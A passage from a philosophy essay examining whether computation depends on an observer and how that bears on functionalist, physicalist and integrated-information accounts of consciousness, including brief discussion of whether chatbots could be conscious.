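3. A motor turns the result into movement.

The program works only with numbers, like a weather model, which does not become the atmosphere when someone connects it to live instruments. In some recent robots, a neural network converts raw sensor readings directly into motor commands, without any human-readable symbols. Lerchner replies that the chips still run on floating-point numbers and on rules that people designed.

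He then argues that if running a program made a robot conscious, the chip would have to be capable of consciousness because of its material alone. That doesn't follow, because a program changes what happens physically in the chip. Water in a basin can lie still or form a whirlpool, so a whirlpool depends on the water's motion as well as its material. A functionalist can likewise say that consciousness in a chip would depend on its electrical activity as well as its material.

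Lerchner says an artificial system might be conscious if it had the right physical constitution, but never because of its program. He takes "constitution" to include a system's dynamics. Finding out whether a running chip has the dynamics that consciousness needs therefore requires studying the chip, not just arguing about alphabets. Lerchner nevertheless concludes that even a machine as capable as a human would be a "non-sentient tool", and that researchers should worry about people mistaking it for a conscious being, not about its welfare.

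### Ma and Kanai's three tiers

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, agree that no one becomes conscious because of how somebody else labels their states. They think Lerchner's argument confuses interpreting a system with what it takes for the system to implement a computation. Calling a voltage "1" is an interpretation, but whether that voltage opens a gate, drives another transistor or changes what the circuit does next is part of the implementation. Like Chalmers, they hold that implementation depends on what the mechanism would have done in other states, not just on one series of voltages.

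They divide the work of identifying a computation into three tiers:

| Tier | What the investigator settles | Example | Can an experiment show it to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | What to call the states | Reading a voltage as a note or a price | No |
| Partition | The system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to consider | Measuring firing rates or membrane voltages | Yes |
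| Grain | How finely to distinguish the states | Treating three states as one | Yes, given a partition and a criterion |

They grant Lerchner's whole argument about labels, including the backwards melody, though they do not need to grant all of it. The converter in his robot belongs to the partition, because it is part of the interface between the system and its surroundings. Once someone has specified the interface, what the circuits do with the resulting numbers does not depend on anyone's vocabulary.

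Ma and Kanai think the system's own dynamics can determine the grain. One way is to choose the grain with the most *effective information*, a measure proposed by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. An experimenter puts the system into each of its states equally often and calculates how much information the starting state provides about the next one. Suppose a device has four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, and if it starts in the fourth, it stays there. If she distinguishes all four, the starting state provides about 0.81 bits of information about the next. If she treats the first three as one state, she can predict the next state perfectly and gets 1 bit. The coarser description therefore scores higher, whatever she calls the states and whichever description she prefers.

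Ma and Kanai then propose two criteria that any computational property must meet if it is to be a candidate for making something conscious:

- *Invariance under relabelling.* The property must stay the same when someone renames the system's variables and leaves its behaviour alone. The angles of a triangle likewise stay the same when someone swaps the x- and y-axes.
- *Organisation under intervention.* The system must have several variables that constrain one another, and changing them must have effects that are characteristic of that organisation.

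A strip made of two metals, as in some thermostats, bends when it warms up, no matter what anyone calls it, and responds reliably to interventions on its temperature. It still fails the second criterion because, at this level of description, it has only one variable, which has nothing to constrain. Meeting both criteria would not be enough to make a system conscious, and Ma and Kanai leave the further requirements to theories of consciousness.

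### A memory network, a table and a chatbot

Ma and Kanai first apply the criteria to a *Hopfield network*, a small network whose nodes influence one another until they settle into one of several stored patterns. For example, five nodes might store the pattern on, on, on, off, off and its exact opposite. If an experimenter flips one or two nodes, the others flip them back. If she flips a third before they do, the network settles into the opposite pattern. Renaming the nodes does not change which patterns the network stores or how many flips it can correct, so these properties meet the first criterion. The way the nodes correct one another meets the second. Ma and Kanai do not suggest that the network is conscious, since it lacks, among other things, a model of itself.

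Suppose someone lists all 32 starting positions of the five nodes in a table, along with the pattern each one leads to. A machine that looks up answers in this table gives the same outputs as the network. But it never passes through a half-settled state, so the experimenter has no nodes to flip partway through. If she changes an entry in the table, that answer changes and no other entry corrects it. The table therefore fails the second criterion, no matter how anyone describes it.

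The third case is a standard *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots. It produces text one piece at a time. Its activations last only for a single pass through the network, and mostly the text so far, any external memory and the fixed weights carry over. Ma and Kanai conclude that such a system, which starts afresh with each conversation, has no variables that sustain one another across conversations, however complex each pass is.

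Their verdict concerns only what lasts between conversations. Within a conversation, every word the model produces becomes part of the text that shapes its later activations. If that text is part of the system, the system has a lasting state that affects itself; otherwise, the model is more like someone who keeps consulting a notepad. The choice of partition sets this boundary, so someone has to decide where the chatbot ends before applying their criteria within a conversation.

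Ma and Kanai leave a fourth case open, which comes from Beautiful Loop, a recent theory of consciousness. The theory describes a system that keeps revising its beliefs about the world and itself. Lerchner has criticised it for mistaking the structure of introspection for introspection itself. The voltages in a computer running such a system would change in the same way whatever anyone called them. But the theory is about beliefs, and Ma and Kanai say someone would still have to show that the system's own dynamics determine which variables count as beliefs, and that the modeller hasn't just chosen them for convenience.

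### Whether the partition brings the observer back

Ma and Kanai admit that a system's dynamics can determine a grain only after somebody has chosen a partition, and they offer no way for the system itself to determine the partition. For example, the experimenter with the four-state device needs a list of states to put the device into before she can measure anything.

Lerchner's remark about readouts and hidden states suggests an objection, which Ma and Kanai spell out on his behalf. Choosing which interventions to consider means listing the permitted changes, and such a list is already an alphabet. On this view, the mapmaker's essential contribution comes before any experiment begins.

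Ma and Kanai answer that a partition, unlike a label, can be empirically wrong. If one person calls 3 volts "G" and another calls it "three dollars", they will still expect the same voltage to come next. But if one neuroscientist treats two groups of neurons as a single unit and another treats them as separate, they may expect different results from stimulating only one group, and they can find out who is right. They add that proponents of rival theories of consciousness agree about where the front and back of the brain's cortex are but disagree about which regions matter for experience, and researchers can test their predictions.

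This is a good answer to the claim that partitioning is just more labelling, but showing that a partition could be wrong doesn't show that it is the only correct one. Some groupings of voltages don't fit Shagrir's gate P, but two others fit it equally well. Different measures may also select different grains in the same system. Ma and Kanai acknowledge this and say that the choice between measures depends on what one takes consciousness to be.

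That still does not amount to dependence on an observer. Given a partition and a measure, the system's organisation is a fact about the system. Which partition matters for consciousness remains open. If some theory of consciousness is true, it determines the answer, and researchers who choose a partition are trying to guess what that theory requires. The answer would depend on observers only if nothing but the researchers' purposes could make one theory better than another.

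The tests that Ma and Kanai rely on are less helpful for machines, though. Researchers can compare each partition with what a person reports experiencing, but nobody knows whether a chatbot's reports reflect any experience, which is what the theory was meant to establish. An experiment may show that a partition predicts everything a chatbot does without showing whether that partition has anything to do with consciousness.

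### Grounding meaning in metabolism

Bishop and Nasuto agree with Lerchner about computation and say more than he does about what a conscious system needs. A living cell constantly rebuilds its own molecules and dies if it stops. Things can therefore go well or badly for it. Bishop and Nasuto think an animal's hunger matters to the animal because of what its body needs, whereas a robot's values come from its engineers. They call their view *metabolic physicalism*.

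They adopt the philosopher Mark Bickhard's account of error, which does not mention interpreters. A representation is correct if acting on it helps keep the organism alive, and incorrect otherwise. This explains why a frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake. It works less well for beliefs that have little to do with survival. Someone who thinks Rembrandt was born in 1600 is wrong, but the mistake does not affect their survival. A patient's optimism might even help her recover despite being unfounded.

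Bishop and Nasuto separate living things from machines using an idea from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. A system has *closure to efficient causation* if it produces whatever makes and maintains its parts. A cell makes the enzymes that drive its reactions, including the reactions that make enzymes, while the machines in a car factory come from other factories. Bishop and Nasuto cite a proof by Rosen's student Aloisius Louie that closure is all-or-nothing, and infer that nobody could achieve it by gradually adding parts to a machine. The all-or-nothing point does not by itself support this inference, because gradual additions can end in an all-or-nothing result, as when people complete a ring by joining hands one after another.

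In one respect, closure does leave the describer fewer choices than a computational partition does. A cell makes its own membrane, so the describer does not have to draw its boundary. If closure does not come in degrees, the describer does not have to choose a cut-off either.

We again have to make choices when we apply the idea to real organisms. Human cells cannot make vitamin B12, but two of their enzymes do not work without it. The body may still be closed if the vitamin counts as food, but not if it counts as part of what drives the reaction, because it comes from outside. Louie's proof is about networks of mathematical mappings. It applies to a cell only after someone has represented the cell as such a network, and that representation is a map by Bishop and Nasuto's own standards.

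Someone also has to say which system counts as the relevant whole. Nasuto and colleagues built a robot controlled by living rat neurons in a dish. Bishop and Nasuto report that it showed no sign of agency or understanding, which they attribute to the system as a whole lacking metabolic organisation. But each neuron in the dish had its own metabolism, as does each cell in a human body. Bishop and Nasuto therefore need a reason to look for a mind in the body and not in its cells, much as Putnam needed a special condition to exclude the swarm of bees.

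Bishop and Nasuto also reply to an earlier manuscript in which Kanai defended much the same position as in his paper with Ma. They accept that voltages affect one another whether or not anyone observes them, but repeat their objection that it takes a mapmaker to identify which systems share a type of organisation. But their own term, "metabolically closed", also describes a type of system. They say they identify each *instance* of consciousness with a particular physical process, not consciousness in general with one type of process. However, they also say it has to be "the relevant process", and nobody can tell which processes are relevant without some general description of them. If a type needs a mapmaker, theirs does too. But if living things were metabolically closed before anyone classified them, systems could also have had Kanai's causal organisation before anyone classified them.

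Bishop and Nasuto's other reply is more substantial: two systems could have the same pattern of causes and effects even if only one has to keep itself alive, and they think only that one has anything at stake. Ma and Kanai don't have to deny this, because they leave open whether consciousness requires biology. The two sides then disagree about which physical facts matter for consciousness, and neither answer makes those facts depend on an observer.

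Bishop and Nasuto write that consciousness is an intrinsic property of living organisation. They also describe *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled pond creature with no nervous system, which contracts when touched and gradually stops responding if the touches continue. If all living organisation is conscious, then so are *Stentor* and bacteria. If only some is, Bishop and Nasuto need a theory to determine which, just as Ma and Kanai use one to choose a partition.

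## What observer-relativity would do to functionalist and physicalist accounts

Bishop and Nasuto hold that computation depends on an observer and that consciousness is a physical process. These claims are consistent, because a physicalist doesn't have to think that minds consist in computing. The observer-relativity of computation would therefore threaten some theories of mind much more than others. The threat to each theory depends on which facts it needs to be observer-independent, and whether those facts would change if someone renamed a system's states or grouped them differently.

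### One system, many machine tables

Putnam's machine functionalism identifies a mental state with a state in a machine table. Renaming the states doesn't threaten the theory, but regrouping them does, because one system can implement several tables, each of which assigns it a different mental state. So the theory needs some fact that makes one table the right one.

One rule would choose the most detailed table, but Shagrir calls this rule ad hoc. The opposite rule would choose the simplest table that is enough to produce the system's behaviour, on the grounds that further detail is irrelevant. Chalmers shows that under this second rule, any two systems that would always behave alike have the same mental states. Suppose two machines give a ticket for every second coin. One has two states, Even and Odd. The other has four states, which it goes through in order, one coin at a time, before starting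 again. If we group its first state with its third and its second with its fourth, it also implements the two-state table. More generally, a theorem about automata guarantees that any two finite automata whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way implement the same simpler automaton, whose outputs also depend on its inputs in that way.

That is behaviourism, which functionalists meant to improve on. They object that a man who believes it will rain may still leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys getting wet, and that a person in agony can suppress every groan.

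Machine tables also raise a problem unrelated to observers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), each state in a machine table is a total state of the system, so someone in pain who wants coffee is in a different state from someone in pain who does not, and no state in the table is simply pain. Chalmers's automata, whose states have separate parts, help with both this problem and observer-relativity, although a system can still implement more than one automaton.

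### Defining pain by its causes and effects

Causal-role functionalists can do without tables. In 1972 the philosopher David Lewis showed how to define several mental states together by their causes and effects, with no mental words left in the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a deliberately simple example, which we can build in three steps:

1. Collect some common beliefs about pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain. Pain tends to cause wincing or moaning, anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with one's body, and the desire to be out of that state.
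2. Replace each mental word with a letter: *x* for pain, *y* for the belief, *z* for the desire and *w* for the anxiety.
3. Say that there are states that fit the resulting description.

The result is a *Ramsey sentence*, named after the philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. The sign ∃ means "there is":

> ∃*x* ∃*y* ∃*z* ∃*w* (bodily injury tends to cause *x*, and *x* tends to cause *y*, *z* and *w*, and *x* tends to cause wincing or moaning)

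Someone is in pain if they have a set of states that fits this description and are now in the state that takes the place of *x*. A serious version would have many more clauses, including the other causes and effects of *y*, *z* and *w*. Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that Lewis's method eliminates the mental words but keeps the words for inputs and outputs. It also keeps the word "cause".

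Relabelling cannot affect such a definition, because the definition contains no labels for inner states. It needs only facts about what causes what.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. His objection shows why the word "cause" matters so much in Lewis's definition. If we replace "tends to cause" with a letter as well, the definition requires only that there be some relation R such that injury bears R to *x*, *x* bears R to *y*, *z* and *w*, and *x* bears R to wincing.

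In logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation, so we can define one on a cork, a key, a coin and a spoon by listing five pairs: injury and cork, cork and key, cork and coin, cork and spoon, cork and wincing. This relation has the required structure, with the cork in the place of pain. Given injury and wincing, the sentence is true of any four things, so we learn little from it beyond how many things there are. Newman's method fits anything to a structure by choosing the relation freely, much as Putnam fitted a rock to an automaton by freely grouping the rock's states.

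The natural reply is that R has to be causation, which rules out the corks because injuries do not cause them and they do not cause wincing. Raatikainen's *Troubles with the Canberra Plan* explains that Lewis divides the words of a theory into new ones, which the theory introduces, and old ones, which people already understand. "Cause" is an old word, so Lewis is entitled to require that R be causation.

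Raatikainen still considers Newman's objection a serious problem for Ramsey sentences in general. If a theory is right about everything we can state in the old words, its Ramsey sentence is almost bound to be true, provided the world contains enough things. Lewis at first required that *exactly one* set of states fit the description, but this makes the sentence too hard to satisfy. The cork and the key could change places, for instance, so more than one arrangement fits and the sentence is false. Lewis later allowed only *natural* properties, which rules out arbitrary collections. Raatikainen replies that "natural" is itself a theoretical word, so the method would eventually replace it with a letter too.

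These difficulties are worse for a theory that says little in the old words than for a definition full of causal claims. But even a definition that keeps the word "cause" leaves some choices about grouping. Signals from an injured foot pass through the spinal cord and several brain regions before the person moans. The injury helps cause activity at more than one of these stages, and that activity helps cause wincing, anxiety and the rest, so more than one state fits the simple definition. Adding clauses to the definition would exclude some of these states. On Lewis's later view, if a few remained, "pain" would refer to them indeterminately. It might then be unsettled which of several neighbouring brain states is pain, but a cork would still be excluded.

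Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, describes a related worry that functional descriptions either apply trivially to any complex system or amount to descriptions of behaviour. He illustrates the general argument with a bucket that becomes a Coke machine. Someone could make any sufficiently complex system behave like a person by changing only its sensors and the devices that carry out its actions. If mappings are unrestricted, its inner states then play all the right roles. Yet new sensors and limbs should not be enough to create a mind, so the system must already have had what matters for having one. But as with the bucket, the added devices would produce most of the behaviour. A causal-role functionalist can also insist that pain cause anxiety *within* the system, not merely that each be followed by the right output.

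### How much detail a copy has to preserve

According to Chalmers's principle of *organisational invariance*, any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kinds of experience. Functionalists can welcome the principle, although Chalmers thinks that experience accompanies the organisation by a law of nature and does not consist in it. His best-known argument for the principle is the *fading qualia* argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience).

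Suppose that a silicon copy of Anna's brain would have no experiences. A surgeon replaces her neurons one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the neurons did. At the start Anna sees a vivid red, and at the end, by assumption, she experiences nothing. Either her experience vanishes when a single chip goes in, which is hard to believe, or it fades. If it fades, there is a time when she experiences only a dull pink. But the chips do what the neurons did, so she still insists that the red is vivid. She would be attentive and rational but badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers thinks this implausible and concludes that the copy would experience what Anna did. (Illusionists, who think everyone is badly wrong about experience, have less reason to be impressed.)

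The argument assumes that we know what each chip has to copy. Chalmers asks for a level of detail fine enough to determine what a system would do in any circumstances, but many levels meet this condition. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses critics of the Neuron Doctrine, the view that the electrical spikes of neurons are the only brain activity needed to explain cognition. If those critics are right, a chip that copied only the spikes might change Anna's organisation at the first operation. As the paper notes, their criticism may mean either that the relevant algorithm includes more than spikes, which a functionalist can accept, or that the chemistry itself matters.

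The replacement can continue after Anna's last neuron has gone. The surgeon could replace two neighbouring chips with one that looks up the pair's responses in a table, then keep merging chips until only one enormous table is left. Anna's behaviour would never change. If gradual replacement always preserved experience, the table would have Anna's experience, and Chalmers finds it troubling that a lookup table might be as conscious as a person. He can answer that merging the chips destroys the organisation that her judgements depend on, so she is no longer a rational person making a mistake. That seems right, but it assumes a level of detail at which judgements exist, and the fading-qualia argument does not identify that level.

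Ma and Kanai make a similar complaint and want the system's own dynamics to select the level. Until something selects it, the principle is incomplete. This incompleteness doesn't make it observer-relative, because if the principle is true at some level, it is true there whatever anyone chooses.

### Type identity and the octopus

Type physicalism, also called the identity theory, goes back to philosophers such as U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart in the 1950s. Its stock example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. The theory does not mention computation or implementation, so someone can accept everything Searle says about syntax and still be a type physicalist.

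The identity theory still has to group brain states into types, because no two C-fibre firings are physically identical. Somebody has to decide how much two brain states may differ and still count as the same type. But C-fibres are thin, lack the fatty sheath that surrounds faster fibres, and conduct signals slowly, and they shared these features before anyone named them. An identity theorist can say that these similarities, rather than a neuroscientist's purposes, make C-fibres a kind.

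Putnam's octopus causes more trouble. If octopuses feel pain without C-fibres, then pain is not C-fibre firing. Lewis, who was an identity theorist as well as the author of the causal definition, had an answer. In the general form that Raatikainen sets out, it runs like this:

1. Pain is whatever state occupies a certain causal role.
2. In human beings, C-fibre firing occupies that role.
3. So in human beings, pain is C-fibre firing.

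A different state may occupy pain's causal role in octopuses, and that state would then be pain in octopuses. The causal definition only helps us find the state, which is physical. But we can then no longer say what human and octopus pains have in common as physical states. The obvious answer is the functionalist's, that they share the role.

An identity theorist could instead look for a broader neural kind that covers both animals. As the kind gets broader, its definition must depend less on the material and more on a pattern of activity. Eventually the kind becomes hard to distinguish from a functional one, and the theorist again has to ask how much detail matters.

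Raatikainen sees a gap in step 2. People describe the role in everyday words such as "wincing", and it is not obvious that anyone could recognise the same role in the vocabulary of physics. Supporters seem to assume that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it. That assumption may need defending if the aim is to deduce everything from physics. Step 2 needs less than this, because if an anaesthetic that silences the fibres also stops the wincing and the anxiety, that would be evidence that the fibres occupy the role, even if physics has no term for wincing.

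Another complaint is that such an identity explains nothing. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) say in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* that an identity that starts from physics will always feel "brute", a bare assertion that two things are one. Even if they are right, a brute fact can still be independent of any observer.

### Which causal powers?

Searle's own view, *biological naturalism*, is that brains produce consciousness through their particular causal powers. In a 1980 passage that Bishop and Nasuto quote, he allows that a machine could think, but only if it were a brain or had "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". Like type physicalism, this view does not rely on the notion of implementing a computation.

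Searle does not say which powers he means. A brain warms the skull, releases hormones, produces electric fields, moves the limbs and changes its own later states. A machine can match some of these effects and not others, so we cannot tell whether its powers are *equivalent* until someone specifies which effects matter. For example, an artificial heart pumps blood as a natural one does, but it does not release hormones.

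If the power that matters is the power of many states to cause one another in a certain pattern, then biological naturalism and causal-role functionalism would imply that the same systems have minds. Searle would reject this, because the same pattern could exist in very different materials, even in trained pigeons. But whether pigeons affect one another in that pattern is a physical fact about them, so his objection can't rest on the observer-relativity of syntax. He needs some other reason to think that pigeons are the wrong material.

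Others have been more specific. Bishop and Nasuto propose metabolism. Ma and Kanai mention an argument by Johannes Kleiner and Tim Ludwig, which assumes that consciousness affects how a system changes over time. Engineers design and test digital chips to suppress any departure from the program, so Kleiner and Ludwig conclude that consciousness could have no such effect on them. Both proposals name a physical feature that a system might lack, and critics can examine whether that feature matters.

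*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* also describes the objection that even a perfect silicon duplicate of a person would lack consciousness, because consciousness depends on the *intrinsic nature* of carbon (what carbon is in itself) rather than on structure. The paper gives a reason to doubt that such a duplicate is possible, which is that in air it would breathe out silicon dioxide, or sand. If the duplicate did have all the causal powers of a person, the objection would differ from Searle's view, on which consciousness depends on causal powers. The appeal to carbon's nature is immune to every argument about observers, but no experiment on what the person and the duplicate do could support it.

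### Choosing the grain by a maximum

*Integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, has a rule for choosing the boundary and grain of a conscious system. The theory equates the amount of consciousness in a system with its *integrated information*, written Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ is the information that the present state of the whole system gives about its next state, minus the information that the parts give separately about theirs. McQueen (2019), in *Illusionist Integrated Information Theory*, explains the idea with small examples and a simplified formula.

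Neurons A and B can each be on or off, and each copies the other's state. If A is on and B is off, at the next step A will be off and B on. If we know the present state of both, we can therefore pick out one of four possible next states, which is 2 bits of information. If we know only that A is on, and ignore its link with B, we learn nothing about whether A will be on next. The same goes for B. The pair has 2 bits as a whole and none in its separate parts, so its Φ is 2.

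If we add a second pair, C and D, which copy each other but have no connection with A and B, the four neurons together give 4 bits. Each pair gives 2 bits on its own, so the Φ of the four is 4 − (2 + 2) = 0.

Under the *exclusion postulate*, only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious. Here each pair is conscious and the group of four is not. Likewise, on this theory, one mind becomes two when surgeons cut the connections between the two halves of a patient's brain, because the whole brain had the highest Φ before the operation and each half has a higher Φ than the whole afterwards. The postulate also applies to grain. If we can describe the same brain neuron by neuron or in larger clusters, only the description with the highest Φ counts.

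This would settle cases that other accounts handle with special rules. A swarm of bees would have a mind of its own only if its Φ were higher than that of any bee, and then no bee would have one. Shagrir's machine with two groupings could have at most one mind. Oddly, though, if A and B joined a larger system with a higher Φ, they would no longer be conscious as a pair, even if they went on copying each other as before. Whether a pair is conscious would then depend on its surroundings, though still not on an observer.

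Someone had to choose Φ as the quantity to maximise, but proponents say the choice was not free. They begin with *axioms*, properties they think we can find in every experience by introspection, and for each axiom they state a *postulate*, a property a physical system must have to support experience. The axiom behind exclusion is that each experience has definite contents and flows at a definite speed. Hendren and colleagues grant that outside observers carry out the calculation, but they call the resulting structure intrinsic because each step translates a property of experience into causal terms.

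Proponents of integrated information theory are right that calculating Φ does not create it, but this does not show that Φ is the right quantity to calculate. McQueen doubts that the theory's axioms even suggest its postulates, let alone entail them. Exclusion supports this doubt, because an experience may have definite limits without the limits of the physical system lying where Φ, rather than some other quantity, is greatest. Proponents have also revised the mathematics several times.

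Theorists do choose the measure, as they choose any hypothesis. But once they have fixed it, every investigator who applies it to a given system gets the same answer, even if that answer is unwelcome. Tononi's theory implies that some flat grids of identical logic gates are more conscious than people. Critics take this as evidence against the theory, not as evidence that whether the grids are conscious depends on the observer.

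### The premise that the case against functionalism needs

The argument from observer-relativity to the falsity of computational functionalism is short:

1. Whether someone is in pain does not depend on how anyone describes her.
2. What a system computes does depend on how someone describes it.
3. So being in pain does not consist in computing something.

This is valid if "computes" in step 2 covers whatever the functionalist has in mind. If only labels depend on the describer, it does not, since no functionalist thinks that pain depends on whether 5 volts means true. The argument needs a further premise:

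Functionalist theories refer to the causes and effects of groups of physical states, but nothing about a system makes its states belong together in those groups independently of an observer.

Ma and Kanai argue that critics of computation assume something like this without showing it. Evidence from actual devices mostly goes against the premise, since the circuits of a working computer favour one grouping and even Shagrir's gates rule out some groupings.

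The premise that grouping physical things always requires an observer is also hard to limit to functionalism. C-fibres, metabolising cells and the causal powers of brains are groupings of physical things too, so a biological naturalist who accepts the premise must treat biology as observer-relative along with computation. She could reply that biological groupings are natural and computational ones are not. That may be right, but then she and the functionalist disagree about which kinds exist in nature, and the argument no longer depends on the observer.

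Physicalism would survive even if computation depended on the observer. We could conclude that pain is some physical condition other than computing, as Searle, Lerchner, Bishop and Nasuto do. Token physicalism is the least threatened, because it doesn't require an account of what all pains have in common. Physicalists can also accept that some facts depend on observers. For example, whether a piece of paper is money depends on people, but physical facts about the paper and the people may together determine whether it is. Physicalism would be in danger if *all* physical facts existed only for a mind, as some readers of Kant believe, but that is a much stronger claim than the claim that computation depends on the observer.

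Ma and Kanai cite a requirement that Kanai and a colleague proposed in 2024, that a theory of consciousness should determine, without an interpreter, whether any fully described physical system is conscious. Most of the accounts here, the biological ones as much as the functionalist ones, don't meet this requirement because they leave open which kinds, powers or levels of detail matter. Integrated information theory comes closest because it has a formula, though the formula may be wrong.

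| Account | What it needs without an observer | What threatens it | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine functionalism | One machine table that counts | One system implements several tables | Use states with separate parts, and accept extra minds if two tables still fit |
| Causal-role functionalism | Causes and effects among a system's states | Newman's objection, and several states that fit one role | Keep "cause" in the definition, and allow some indeterminacy |
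| Organisational invariance | A level of detail that matters for experience | The fading-qualia argument does not select one | Let the system's own dynamics select it |
| Type physicalism | Kinds of brain state | Animals that feel pain with different nervous systems | Identify pain with a physical state species by species |
| Biological naturalism | Causal powers that produce consciousness | Searle does not say which powers | Name a power and give a reason to think it matters |
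| Integrated information theory | A quantity whose maximum fixes boundary and grain | The axioms may not support the choice of Φ | Treat Φ as a hypothesis that could be false |
| Token physicalism | Particular physical states | Only the view that all physical facts depend on minds | That view goes far beyond the claim about computation |
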